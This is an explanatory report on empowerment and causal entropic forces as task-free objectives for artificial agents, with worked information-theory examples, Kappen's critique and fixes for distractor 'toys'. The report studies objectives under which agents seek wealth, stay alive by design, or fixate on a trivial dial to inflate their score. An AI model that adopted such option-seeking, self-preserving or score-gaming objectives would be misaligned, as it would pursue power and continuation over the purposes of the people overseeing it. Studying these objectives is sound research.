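# Maximising future options as an objective for artificial agents: empowerment, wealth and the claim that trading and learning follow

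## The idea and the concepts it needs

An artificial agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its designer usually gives it a task, such as winning at chess or fetching a parcel, and a score for how well it does. Since 2005, some researchers working across robotics, biology and physics have tried leaving out the task. The agent's only standing instruction is then to keep as many futures open to itself as it can.

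Taken together, proponents of this idea claim that an agent which only keeps its future options open will look purposeful, grow richer and go on learning. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), summarise their version as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and propose it as a candidate for a general principle of adaptive behaviour. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross went further in his November 2013 talk *A new equation for intelligence*, describing intelligence itself as a physical process that tries to maximise "future freedom of action". He said his software had balanced a pole, used a tool and made money trading stocks without being instructed to. Jacob Cannell, in the forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, expects agents of this kind to seek knowledge and wealth, and to develop curiosity as a subgoal.

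### An agent, its world and its objective

An agent and its world form a loop. At each step the agent's sensor picks up something about the state of the world, the agent chooses an action, and the action and the current state together produce the next state. The state is the whole condition of the world, including the agent's own body, while the observation is only the part that reaches the sensor. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), show why the difference matters with the example of a person turning the page of a book. Turning it with the left hand and turning it with the right have the same result if the sensor registers only which page is open, but different results if it also registers the hands. Anyone counting an agent's possible outcomes must therefore first decide which outcomes count as different.

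A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. The horizon is the number of future steps the objective covers. For an agent that maximises its future options, a narrow corridor that leads to a large hall is a poor place to stand if the horizon is two steps and a good one if it is twenty. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) likewise states that, for agents that maximise their influence over future states, a short horizon will in general lead to different actions from a long one.

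*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) explains that a human designer usually writes a performance signal that encodes what the agent is for. This works, but it takes prior knowledge and sometimes subtle design, and the designer must start again for the next task. The paper instead computes the objective from what the agent's actions can bring about from its current situation. It compares this to a goalkeeper who has no idea where a penalty will go and stands in the middle of the goal because that leaves the most saves within reach. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a review of the first years of this work, says that such an objective should be computable from the agent's local knowledge, apply to any body in any world, and refer to no particular task.

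The agent acts "without a goal" only in the sense that nobody gives it a target; it still has an objective. Wissner-Gross told Inside Science, for *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), that his system "does not require the explicit specification of a goal", and it is true that nobody tells the software that the pole should end up vertical. But somebody still chooses the quantity the software maximises, along with the horizon, the sensors and the model of the world it uses for prediction. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can affect the outcome.

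An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. Options are ordinarily an instrumental goal. Salge and colleagues observe that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in the house. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the general point that any agent with a goal it has not yet achieved has a reason to avoid states from which fewer goals remain attainable. The proposal to maximise options treats them as a final goal instead.

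Someone who saves for a house eventually buys it, and in doing so gives up most of the other things the money could have bought. An agent whose final goal is to keep its options open would spend the money only on something that opened up still more options. Wissner-Gross accepts this, but he argues that such an agent will still seem to have goals, since it will go through a tunnel to reach the wider space beyond, or tie up its money in an investment to have more wealth later. Its particular aims would then be means to freedom of action.

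The word "option" has three uses in this literature. In this report, a future option is an outcome that an agent could still bring about. In finance, an option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, on or before a fixed date. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, an option is a packaged course of action that runs over several steps, such as "walk to the door", with its own rule for when to stop. An agent can have options of the last two kinds but few future options. For example, a prisoner may hold a financial option, and an agent may know many packaged courses of action that all end in the same place.

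### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

To maximise its options, an agent needs a way to measure them numerically. Most proposals take their measure from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. They rely almost entirely on three quantities, which can be explained with coins and a light switch.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome. Give each outcome with probability *p* a surprise of log₂(1/*p*), where log₂ of a number is the power to which one must raise 2 to get it, and average the surprises, weighting each by its probability:

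H = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

For a fair coin, each side has a surprise of log₂ 2, which is 1, so the entropy is 1 bit. For a coin with two heads, it is 0. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprise of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. Entropy as a function of the probability of heads, which MacKay (2003) calls the binary entropy function, is highest for a fair coin and falls to zero when either side is certain. When all outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is the logarithm of their number. Ten such outcomes have an entropy of 3.32 bits (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*), and twenty have 4.32, since doubling the number of equally likely outcomes always adds one bit.

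Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. Suppose a badly wired wall switch should turn a lamp on when it is up and off when it is down, but sometimes does the opposite. (The standard example, in MacKay, is a disk drive that occasionally flips a bit.) Someone sets the switch by tossing a fair coin. The lamp is then on half the time, however bad the wiring, so a person who sees neither the switch nor the lamp has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp. Seeing the switch usually reduces that uncertainty, and the mutual information is the size of the reduction.

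| How often the lamp does the opposite | Uncertainty about the lamp | Uncertainty left after seeing the switch | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 time in 10 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1 time in 4 | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A lamp that always does the opposite of what the switch is set to gives as much control as one that always matches it, because the person using the switch can reverse their choice. The more important row is the one where the lamp goes wrong half the time. Its state varies as much as before but no longer depends on the switch. Entropy measures all of this variation, while mutual information measures only the part related to the action. An agent that maximised entropy could therefore stay in a room of randomly flickering lamps, whereas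 one that maximised mutual information would look for a switch that works.

Mutual information also depends on habit. Suppose the owner of the switch that fails one time in ten leaves it up nine times in ten instead of tossing a coin. The lamp is now on 82 per cent of the time, its entropy is 0.68 bits, and the mutual information drops from 0.53 to 0.21 bits. If the owner never touches the switch, the mutual information is zero, even though the owner could control the lamp as well as before. Channel capacity removes the effect of habit because it is the largest mutual information between input and output that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. For this switch, tossing a fair coin achieves that maximum, so the capacity is 0.53 bits however the owner uses the switch.

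Klyubin and colleagues point out a second advantage of capacity. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show which of two variables affects the other. A barometer reading carries information about the weather, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Capacity is defined for an input that someone sets freely before observing the output, so the capacity from the needle to the weather is zero. Klyubin and colleagues use the term empowerment for the capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations.

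### Where the idea came from

Board game players had a rough version of the idea first. In Othello, the player with more discs at the end wins, but strong players learned to value mobility, the number of legal moves open to them. Klyubin and colleagues call this a breakthrough in the game's strategy, and they looked for the same pattern elsewhere. A bacterium that feeds on sugar does well to swim where sugar is dense, since it will live longer and can reach more places. A high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates and companions, and a person with more money has more opportunities. In all three cases the creature moves towards situations in which it could do more, but neither sugar, rank nor money works as a general measure, since a bacterium, for example, has no use for money.

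The three researchers chose channel capacity as the common measure because, unlike a count of moves, it accounts for several actions having the same result and for one action having different results on different occasions. They also had a biological motive. Evolution's feedback is sparse because it comes mainly through death. An animal with a local signal of how much it could do from where it stood could use that signal to guide its behaviour long before its mistakes killed it. This remains a hypothesis, and Salge and colleagues wrote eight years later that the work so far did not provide a conclusive argument for it.

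Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, reached a similar idea from physics. They imagined a force that pushes a system towards states with a greater variety of possible future paths, and measured that variety by an entropy over whole paths. They list computer programs for the board game Go among their inspirations, and describe them as maximising accessible future game states. But the Go programs of the time had an external goal: they played out many random continuations and preferred the moves that most often led to a win. Othello players likewise want mobility in order to win. The games are good evidence that options are useful to someone with a goal, but weaker evidence about an agent without one.

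Reactions to the paper in 2013 were curious and a little wary. Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute told Inside Science that it was provocative and "not science as usual". The computer scientist Jeff Clune had reservations, though he said they might be due to differences in jargon between fields. Work on the idea has continued. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies the measure to agents built on language models, and *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compares an agent that seeks varied paths with one that seeks empowerment, using identical starting points.

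### Four claims in one

The promise that an agent will grow rich and wise by keeping its options open is really four claims, and they can fail separately.

1. Measurement: there is a number for how many future options an agent has, and one can compute it without naming a task.
2. Wealth: an agent's wealth is a measure of that number.
3. Trading: an agent that maximises its options will therefore buy low and sell high.
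4. Learning: such an agent will also go on learning about its world, with no separate instruction to do so.

The measurement claim is the most developed, but there are several competing ways to measure options. Entropy and channel capacity give different results for the flickering lamp, and both depend on the horizon and the choice of sensor.

Klyubin and colleagues claim only that more money means more options, which hardly anyone would deny. Wissner-Gross makes a stronger claim in the short essay *Engines Of Freedom*, writing that "wealth is arguably just a measure of freedom", and Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that their entropy could supply a new physical definition of wealth. The stronger claim is much harder to defend, because a prisoner can be rich without being free. Salge and colleagues also list being rich, being healthy and being free as three separate conditions that people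 prefer.

The proponents' evidence that trading follows is a demonstration on a simulated stock whose price moved within a range. The inference needs more than the wealth claim, because an agent can profit from a low price only if it has grounds to expect a higher one. The agent's willingness to gamble also depends on how fast options grow with wealth. If a second million adds far fewer options than the first, an agent that maximises options will refuse gambles that an agent that maximises money would take.

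Researchers disagree most openly about learning. Cannell argues that an agent which cannot yet predict the effects of its actions must first explore, so curiosity follows from seeking control. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment is not designed for exploration, because an agent that has high empowerment where it is has no reason to learn more, even if it knows little about its environment. Part of the disagreement is about whether the agent maximises the options it actually has or those it believes it has. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, computed from how the world really responds to actions, from subjective empowerment, computed from what the agent believes about those responses. The paper proposes that exploring raises the agent's empowerment because it reduces uncertainty. Learning how a lock works, for example, changes what the agent can count on doing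 with it, even though the lock stays the same.

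## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can change its future

Of the competing measures of future options, empowerment has the longest history. Its definition applies channel capacity to what an agent does. Suppose an agent is in state *s* and its horizon is *n* steps. List every sequence of *n* actions it could carry out and, for each sequence, work out the probabilities of the states that could follow. The sequences are the inputs of a channel, and the state *n* steps later is its output. The agent's *n*-step empowerment in *s* is the capacity of that channel:

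E(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of I(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *A* is the sequence of actions, *S*′ is the later state, and *p*(*a*) is the probability of choosing sequence *a*. Jung and colleagues treat a sequence of *n* actions as one large action, so the same formula works for any *n*.

As with the lamp and its switch, the mutual information is the entropy of the outcome minus the entropy left for someone who knows the action:

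I(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = H(*S*′ | *s*) − H(*S*′ | *A*, *s*)

An agent therefore scores highly only where its actions can lead to many different outcomes and each action has a fairly predictable result.

### Counting outcomes in a corridor

In a deterministic world every action has exactly one result, so the second entropy is zero. The first entropy is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely. The agent can always make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each outcome and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, as Salge and colleagues show.

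Suppose an agent is in a corridor of five cells. At each step it can move left, move right or stay, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. Two steps give nine sequences. From the centre, three of the nine return the agent to its starting cell (stay twice, left then right, right then left), two end one cell to the left, two end one cell to the right, and one ends in each end cell. The agent can reach all five cells, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. From an end cell, five of the nine sequences leave it in the same place, three take it one cell along and one takes it two cells along. It can reach three cells, so its empowerment there is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

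The maximisation in the formula matters even in this small case. If the agent at the centre chose each of the nine sequences with equal probability, it would end up in the middle more often than at the walls, and the mutual information would be only 2.20 bits. To reach 2.32 bits, it has to favour the sequences that lead to the rarer end positions.

Klyubin and colleagues did the same count on an endless square grid where the agent can step in four directions or stand still. In *n* steps it can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells. That is 13 cells for two steps and 61 for five, which gives a five-step empowerment of 5.93 bits. They also suggest representing death by giving all the agent's actions the same effect once a predator has eaten it, which makes its empowerment zero. An agent that seeks empowerment then has a reason to stay alive without a separate instruction to do so.

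### Noise, and how to compute the capacity

When actions have noisy results, counting the possible outcomes is no longer enough to measure empowerment. The light switch that does the opposite one time in ten has two possible results, but its capacity is 0.531 bits, not 1. Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of outcomes, and for this switch that number is 2 to the power 0.531, or about 1.4. A fair coin gives 0 bits, like the lamp that goes wrong half the time, because the agent can choose when to toss it but not how it lands.

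For noisy worlds, researchers usually compute the capacity with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. Suppose the agent has three actions: set the faulty switch up, set it down, or let a fair coin decide whether the lamp is on. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Give every action the same probability, here one third. No action may start at zero, because the later steps only multiply these probabilities and could never bring it back.
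2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall. The lamp is on with probability (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3, which is 0.5.
3. For each action, measure how far its own outcomes differ from the overall ones: *d*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*′ | *a*) log₂ [*p*(*s*′ | *a*) / *p*(*s*′)]. This gives 0.531 for up, 0.531 for down and 0 for the coin.
4. Average these numbers, weighting each by the probability of its action. The result, 0.354 bits, is the first estimate of empowerment.
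5. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power *d*(*a*), then rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one. Up and down rise to 0.371 each and the coin falls to 0.257.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate hardly changes.

The second estimate is 0.394 bits and the third 0.428. After ten updates the estimate is 0.524, and it keeps rising towards 0.531 as the algorithm reduces the probability of the coin towards zero, because the coin adds nothing to the agent's options.

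The method is exact in the limit but takes a lot of computation. With five possible moves at each step, scoring a single state means considering 3,125 sequences of five steps, or nearly ten million of ten steps. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, judged the method unsuitable for a robot that has to act in real time. One shortcut, which Salge and colleagues describe, keeps only the few short sequences that add most to the score and builds longer ones from where those end. More recent work trains neural networks to estimate the score.

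Continuous worlds, where positions can differ by any amount, pose a further problem. If nothing is random, two different actions will almost always lead to slightly different places, so every state gets the maximum score. If the actions are continuous too, the score can be infinite. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise, which can represent the limited precision of the agent's sensors or motors. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise adds noise to the sensor. It then uses a method called water-filling to divide a limited amount of effort among the directions in which the agent can push the world, giving more to those where the push has most effect. The designer chooses the size of the noise, which determines how small a difference still counts as a different future.

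### Choices that change the score

Some published definitions end the channel at the agent's sensor, and others end it at the state of the world. The original version uses the sensor, so it measures the options that *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) calls "available and visible" to an organism. The same researchers had already illustrated this by putting a box on their endless grid. If the agent can push the box and perceive it, two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places and so count as different outcomes. Five-step empowerment then rises from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it. If the agent can push the box but not perceive it, every cell scores 5.93 bits, as if there were no box, even though the agent moves it just as much as before.

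Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that empowerment over the state can exceed empowerment over the observation by at most the greatest uncertainty about the state that can remain after an observation. The two are therefore equal when the sensor is perfect. With the invisible box, up to 1.86 bits of the agent's influence can go unobserved.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its present situation. Imagine two houses, each with a reliable light switch, but with the wiring reversed in one of them. An agent that knows which house it is in has 1 bit of empowerment. If it doesn't know, and thinks both equally likely, it has 0 bits, because either switch position turns the lamp on half the time. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* calls the 0-bit figure context-free empowerment, and notes that an agent needs the context-dependent kind to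 guide its actions. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, showed that knowing more about the context never lowers average empowerment.

Suppose the agent finds out which house it is in after its first step, before it touches the switch. Klyubin and colleagues' definition uses open-loop actions, which the agent fixes in advance. A fixed plan can't depend on the wiring, so the agent's empowerment over the final state of the lamp is still 0. With closed-loop actions, which respond to what happens on the way, it is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most settings and would take much more computation. Capdepuy had worked out a closed-loop version, and several recent papers prefer one. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based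 Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use a closed-loop measure that covers the whole path and not only its end. They point out that it can never be smaller than the open-loop one, because a fixed plan is a policy that ignores observations.

Feedback makes ordinary mutual information misleading, however. Belikov describes a robot that watches a dealer lay cards on a table and waves one hand for red and the other for black. Afterwards anyone can reconstruct every wave from the stack of cards. The waves and the cards share one bit per card, yet the robot has influenced nothing. Closed-loop definitions therefore use directed information, a quantity that James Massey introduced in 1990:

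I(*A* → *S*) = Σ I(*A*₁, …, *A*ₜ ; *S*ₜ | *S*₁, …, *S*ₜ₋₁)

At each step *t*, this measures only how much knowing the actions so far improves a prediction of the next state from the earlier states. The robot's waves don't improve the prediction of the next card, so its score is zero. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that the mutual information between the two sequences is the sum of two flows, one from the agent to its surroundings and one in the other direction. Empowerment should include only the first.

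The horizon changes the score most visibly. In the corridor, each cell scores as follows, in bits:

| Horizon | End cell | Cell next to the end | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 |
| 3 steps | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 4 steps | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

With a horizon of one step, the centre scores no higher than its neighbours. With four steps, the agent can reach any cell from any other, so every cell has the same score. An agent that can reach everything has no reason to prefer one place to another, which Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". They note that the same thing happens if the sensor records every action the agent has taken, since each sequence of actions then has a distinct outcome wherever the agent starts.

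A short horizon can also hide influence completely. Belikov gives the example of an agent that chooses 0 or 1 twice, after which the world shows 1 if the two choices differed and 0 if they matched. A staircase light with a switch on each floor works the same way. If the agent chooses at random, an observer who sees only one choice learns nothing about the result, so the one-step scores add up to zero. The two choices together determine the result, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

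### The score and the behaviour

Empowerment is a number attached to a state, and it doesn't specify what the agent should do there. Karl and colleagues write that it "only computes a scalar". An agent that seeks empowerment uses a separate policy to look for states with high scores, rather than acting according to the probabilities *p*(*a*) that achieve the capacity. At the centre of the corridor, those probabilities send the agent to each of the five cells equally often, so an agent that followed them would end up somewhere else four times out of five. Klyubin and colleagues note that an agent could follow them if its aim were to pass as much information as possible through its actions to its own sensor. For an agent that seeks empowerment, the maximising choice of *p*(*a*) is what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call "a device for scoring the state".

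Karl and colleagues list ways to make such a policy. In the simplest, the agent predicts the next state for each available action and takes the action whose next state scores highest. With a horizon of two steps, an agent at the end of the corridor scores 1.58 bits for staying and 2.00 for moving, so it moves. It then moves to the centre, which scores 2.32, and stays there. Where states are continuous, the agent can push in the direction in which the score rises fastest. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes this classical controller as a loop that repeats until the agent settles. Both methods can get stuck, because neither will take the agent through a low-scoring state to reach a better one. The alternative is to use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The agent then maximises the total over many steps, so it will pass through low-scoring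 states to reach better ones.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment from effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the capacity, the most influence the agent could have from a state. Effective empowerment is the influence it has when it behaves in a particular way. An owner who leaves the faulty switch up nine times in ten has a potential empowerment of 0.53 bits and an effective empowerment of 0.21 bits. Capdepuy had earlier made the same distinction between potential and actual information flow.

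Ji and colleagues use a hiker to explain the difference between potential and effective empowerment. A hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the summit, where all the trails begin, and stays there. One who maximises effective empowerment sets off down a different trail each time. In their formal version, the input to the channel is a "skill", a closed-loop policy that the agent picks at the start, and the output is the state at a random later time. Many learning methods that researchers describe in terms of empowerment train agents like the second hiker. They produce a varied set of skills from a given starting point, but no policy that looks for better starting points. The proposal to keep one's options open describes the first hiker, who can score well without taking any of the trails.

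### Mirrors, echoes and toys

If the channel ends at the agent's own sensor, the agent can easily get a high score. Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gives two examples. In a world of text, a command that prints back whatever the agent types gives it almost complete control over what it reads next. A message of twenty letters carries up to 94 bits, while a command that opens any one of eight doors carries 3, so an agent that maximises empowerment would prefer echoing text to opening a door. A mirror in a three-dimensional world has a similar effect, because every gesture the agent makes shows up in what it sees.

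Cannell proposes ending the channel at the state of the world, as the agent's model predicts it. Standing in front of a mirror then adds nothing, because the agent's posture is part of the state whether or not a mirror reflects it. The proposal handles the echo less well, because the letters on a screen are also part of the world's state. Belikov's examples show the same problem. One agent fills a notebook with random symbols, and every possible page is a different state of the world. Two others exchange arbitrary messages, each replying predictably to what the other sends, and both get the highest possible score without accomplishing anything.

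The repair also has a drawback, because an agent observes its sensor directly but has to infer the state. It therefore needs a model of the world, and any error in the model becomes an error in the score. The original definition was attractive partly because an agent could compute it from its own sensors and actions. Cannell adds that the formula treats the agent as a black box outside the world whose output always gets through, although in reality somebody could unplug it, so the model must include the agent itself. The formula also counts actions that the agent could never find in practice, but that is a problem about learning.

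The toy is a harder case, because changing the target from sensor to state doesn't help. Belikov imagines an agent that gets hooked on a switch with many settings. Suppose the end cell of the corridor contains a dial with a thousand settings, and an agent standing there can turn it to any of them in one action. With two steps, the agent at the dial can set it and stay, set it and step away, or leave it alone and walk two cells off. That makes 2,001 outcomes, or 10.97 bits. From the next cell there are 1,003 outcomes, or 9.97 bits. From the centre the agent can reach the dial but has no time to turn it, so its score is still 2.32 bits. The end cell was one of the two worst places in the corridor and is now the best, so the agent stays there for good. An agent that maximises effective empowerment turns the dial endlessly, while one that maximises potential empowerment need not touch it, because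 being able to turn it is enough.

Staying at the dial is correct behaviour under the definition, because the agent there has two thousand futures to choose from. These futures are trivial, but empowerment gives every distinguishable outcome the same weight, so the difference between settings 412 and 413 counts as much as any other. Making the agent leave would require adding something that the definition doesn't include.

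Belikov doubts that changing the agent can solve the problem and proposes changing its surroundings instead. He first suggests making every action use energy. When energy runs low, the agent's movements become unreliable or some actions stop working, which lowers its empowerment, so it has to recharge. This gives the agent a reason to leave the toy, but it can return afterwards, and it wouldn't need to leave at all if the charger were next to the toy. The approach also works only if the agent looks far enough ahead to account for the energy loss. Belikov's second suggestion is to add other agents, who may disturb the toy, compete for it or change the world around it. He concedes that this fails if the others are predictable or if they settle into keeping one toy each.

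Csaky changes the objective instead. He proves that an agent with plain empowerment as its objective can choose a "settable distractor" of any size, such as a dial connected to nothing, and learn none of what it was supposed to find out. His remedy is a relevance gate, which gives the agent credit for controlling something only if changing it would improve later evidence about a chosen set of facts or alter the later reward from a task. However, someone now has to specify the facts or the task, which loses the original attraction of empowerment, that it needed neither.

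The most common fix is to count only some parts of the world. If the corridor agent's score depends only on its own position, the dial no longer affects the score and the centre is again the best place. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* builds this choice into the definition, using a table of numbers to select the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, also restrict what counts for an agent in Crafter, a survival game in which the player collects materials and makes tools. The agent can use everything it observes to choose its actions, but its empowerment covers only its inventory, the items it is carrying. They leave out health, hunger and thirst because an agent with full control over its health would have to be able to lower it as well as raise it.

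Counting the inventory is a sensible choice for a survival game, and it depends on knowing what the game is about. It also affects how to interpret the results, because if an agent can raise its score only through what it could later carry, it gathers things partly because the score counts the inventory.

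## Variety of future paths as the objective

Empowerment measures where an agent's actions could take it by the end of its horizon, and it leaves out whatever the agent can't influence. Other researchers count whole paths, which are complete histories of what a system does from now until the horizon. An agent with this objective tries to keep as wide a variety of paths open as it can. Some versions count paths whether or not the agent has any control over which one occurs.

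### The causal entropic force

Wissner-Gross and Freer based their version of the objective on entropic forces. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules can take far more crumpled shapes than straight ones, so random jostling tends to crumple them again. Physicists write such a force as F = T∇S, where T is the temperature, S is the entropy, and ∇S is the direction and steepness of its fastest rise.

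Wissner-Gross and Freer keep this formula but change what the entropy covers. Instead of the shapes a system could have now, it covers the paths the system could follow from now on:

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), taken at X₀

Here x(0) is the present state, x(t) is one path from there to the horizon τ, and Pr is the probability of that path. The integral is taken over all the paths. X is the set of paths that share a starting state, and X₀ is the set that starts from the system's present state. Boltzmann's constant k_B and the choice of natural logarithm only affect the units, so the causal path entropy S_c is ordinary entropy with paths as the outcomes. The "causal path temperature" T_c sets the strength of the force F and isn't the temperature of any object.

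In the simulations, random jolts constantly disturb the system. The formula averages the direction of the first jolt across the possible paths, giving more weight to jolts that lead to more varied paths, and the force pushes the system in that average direction. The force disappears if the horizon is zero or if every place is like every other. It also disappears if nothing is random, because the system then has only one path. Empowerment, by contrast, still works in a deterministic world.

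### Four demonstrations

The paper applies the force to four simulated systems, which don't include the stock-trading demonstration from Wissner-Gross's talk. In the simplest system, a particle in a two-dimensional box moves to the centre, where it is farthest from the walls. Random drift alone would leave the particle's most likely position where it started.

The next system is a cart with a pole hinged to it, and the force acts only on the cart. The pole starts hanging down, and the cart swings it up and keeps it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that swinging an upright pole to any other angle takes little energy. A whirling pole would also reach every angle, but mostly while turning in one direction.

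The other two systems imitate tests psychologists give animals. In the tool puzzle, a large disc stands for the animal. A small disc lies loose nearby, and another is stuck in a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. The large disc knocks the loose disc into the tube, freeing the one inside, then pushes the freed disc around. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments each have a handle, and a string joins the handles. Pulling both handles together brings a target object within reach, while pulling one alone has much less effect and may draw the string away from the other disc. Although the force acts on each disc independently, the two line up and push down on their handles at the same time.

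These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own energy, such as the energy needed to lift the pole, and the horizon was longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle. The researchers also chose the masses and drag in the cooperation puzzle so that pulling together would work much better than pulling alone. The simulation calculates the force and adds it to the ordinary mechanics; nothing in nature is known to exert it on carts or discs. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that living things could approximate it by using a learned model of their world to imagine many futures, and that this might help them survive.

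### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argues that the force in these demonstrations should be exactly zero. The argument is short.

1. At each step, the new state is the old state plus a predictable change plus a random jolt. The jolt follows a bell curve. All four demonstrations fit this description.
2. The next state depends only on the present one, which makes this a Markov process. The probability of a path is therefore the product of the probabilities of its steps.
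3. Entropy is an average of logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The path entropy is therefore the entropy of the first step, plus the average entropy of the second, and so on up to the horizon.
4. The entropy of a bell curve depends on its width and not on where its centre is. Gravity and the motion of the pole shift the centre, so they drop out.
5. In the demonstrations the jolts have the same width everywhere. Every term in the sum is then the same whatever the starting state, so the path entropy has no slope and the force is zero.

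A random walk in the five-cell corridor shows the same thing. At each step the walker tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go left or right, and stays put if a wall blocks it. A toss at the wall still has two distinct results, staying put or moving away, so it adds 1 bit of path entropy, as it does in the centre. Over three steps the path entropy is 3 bits from every cell, so the walker has no reason to prefer the middle.

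The walls of the box do not make the argument work, because they are elastic. Kappen notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe all their collisions this way. A particle that bounces off an elastic wall follows the mirror image of the path it would have taken through the wall. If the state includes its velocity, the paths that bounce remain distinct from those that don't, so the wall neither removes paths nor merges them. An absorbing wall, by contrast, ends any path that reaches it. If the corridor has open ends and a walker that falls off makes no more moves, the three-step path entropy is 2 bits from an end cell, 2.75 from the next cell and 3 from the centre. This gives the walker a reason to stay in the middle, but only because paths end at the edges.

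Partial observation is another way to avoid the problem. If some variables are hidden, the visible part of the present state doesn't contain everything relevant to the next step, so the visible process isn't Markov and its path entropy need not be the simple sum in step 3. Kappen allows that this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the box or the pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer don't say that their results need hidden variables.

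Making the time steps infinitely short doesn't help either, because the path entropy then diverges. One can replace it with a relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system. This quantity does vary with the state and could produce a force, but the force depends on the reference system, which the original paper doesn't specify.

Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply. The objection holds for the entropy they defined, so if the simulated particle did move to the centre, the program must have been responding to something else, possibly the variety of end positions. A particle that starts against a wall can only end up on one side of its starting point, which lowers the entropy of its end positions by 1 bit compared with open space. A programmer known as dyth tried to reimplement the particle-in-a-box experiment by estimating how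 likely each end position was. The reimplementation "cannot reproduce the experiment reliably", and in one published example it pushes the particle the wrong way. The programmer blames an error in the code, so the failure is only weak evidence against the original result.

Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): "Causal Entropic Forces"*, makes a different complaint, about priority. Canessa compares the main equations with similar ones in a 2004 paper, also by Canessa, which also derived a force from the slope of an entropy. The equations closely resemble each other, but the older theory assigns probabilities to the states a system may be in, not to the paths it may follow over a horizon. Canessa does not raise the problem that the force may be zero.

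### Counting the paths equally

A later version, in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), avoids Kappen's result by giving every available future path the same probability. Entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths, and that number can differ from place to place. The probability of a choice now depends on how many paths follow from it. Suppose a road forks, and the left branch later splits into three roads while the right one never splits. A walker who tosses a coin at the fork goes left half the time. If all four complete routes are equally likely, the walker goes left three times in four, because three of the routes begin that way.

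Simple programs also count futures directly. In *AutonomousAgents*, Fishberg, Wong and Huver describe a maze-running agent that simulates many ways of continuing after a left turn and after a right turn, then takes the turn with more "acceptable" outcomes. This is easy to compute, but someone has to decide which outcomes are acceptable.

Agents can behave in ways that look organised without counting futures. In *Entropically Driven Agents*, Andrecut (2025) simulates walkers that look only at the neighbouring cells of a grid. They move at random into free cells and stop while they are touching at least two others. They still gather into long chains, which span the grid once about 46 per cent of its cells are occupied. When walkers are placed at random and don't move, spanning the grid requires about 59 per cent occupancy.

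### The maximum occupancy principle

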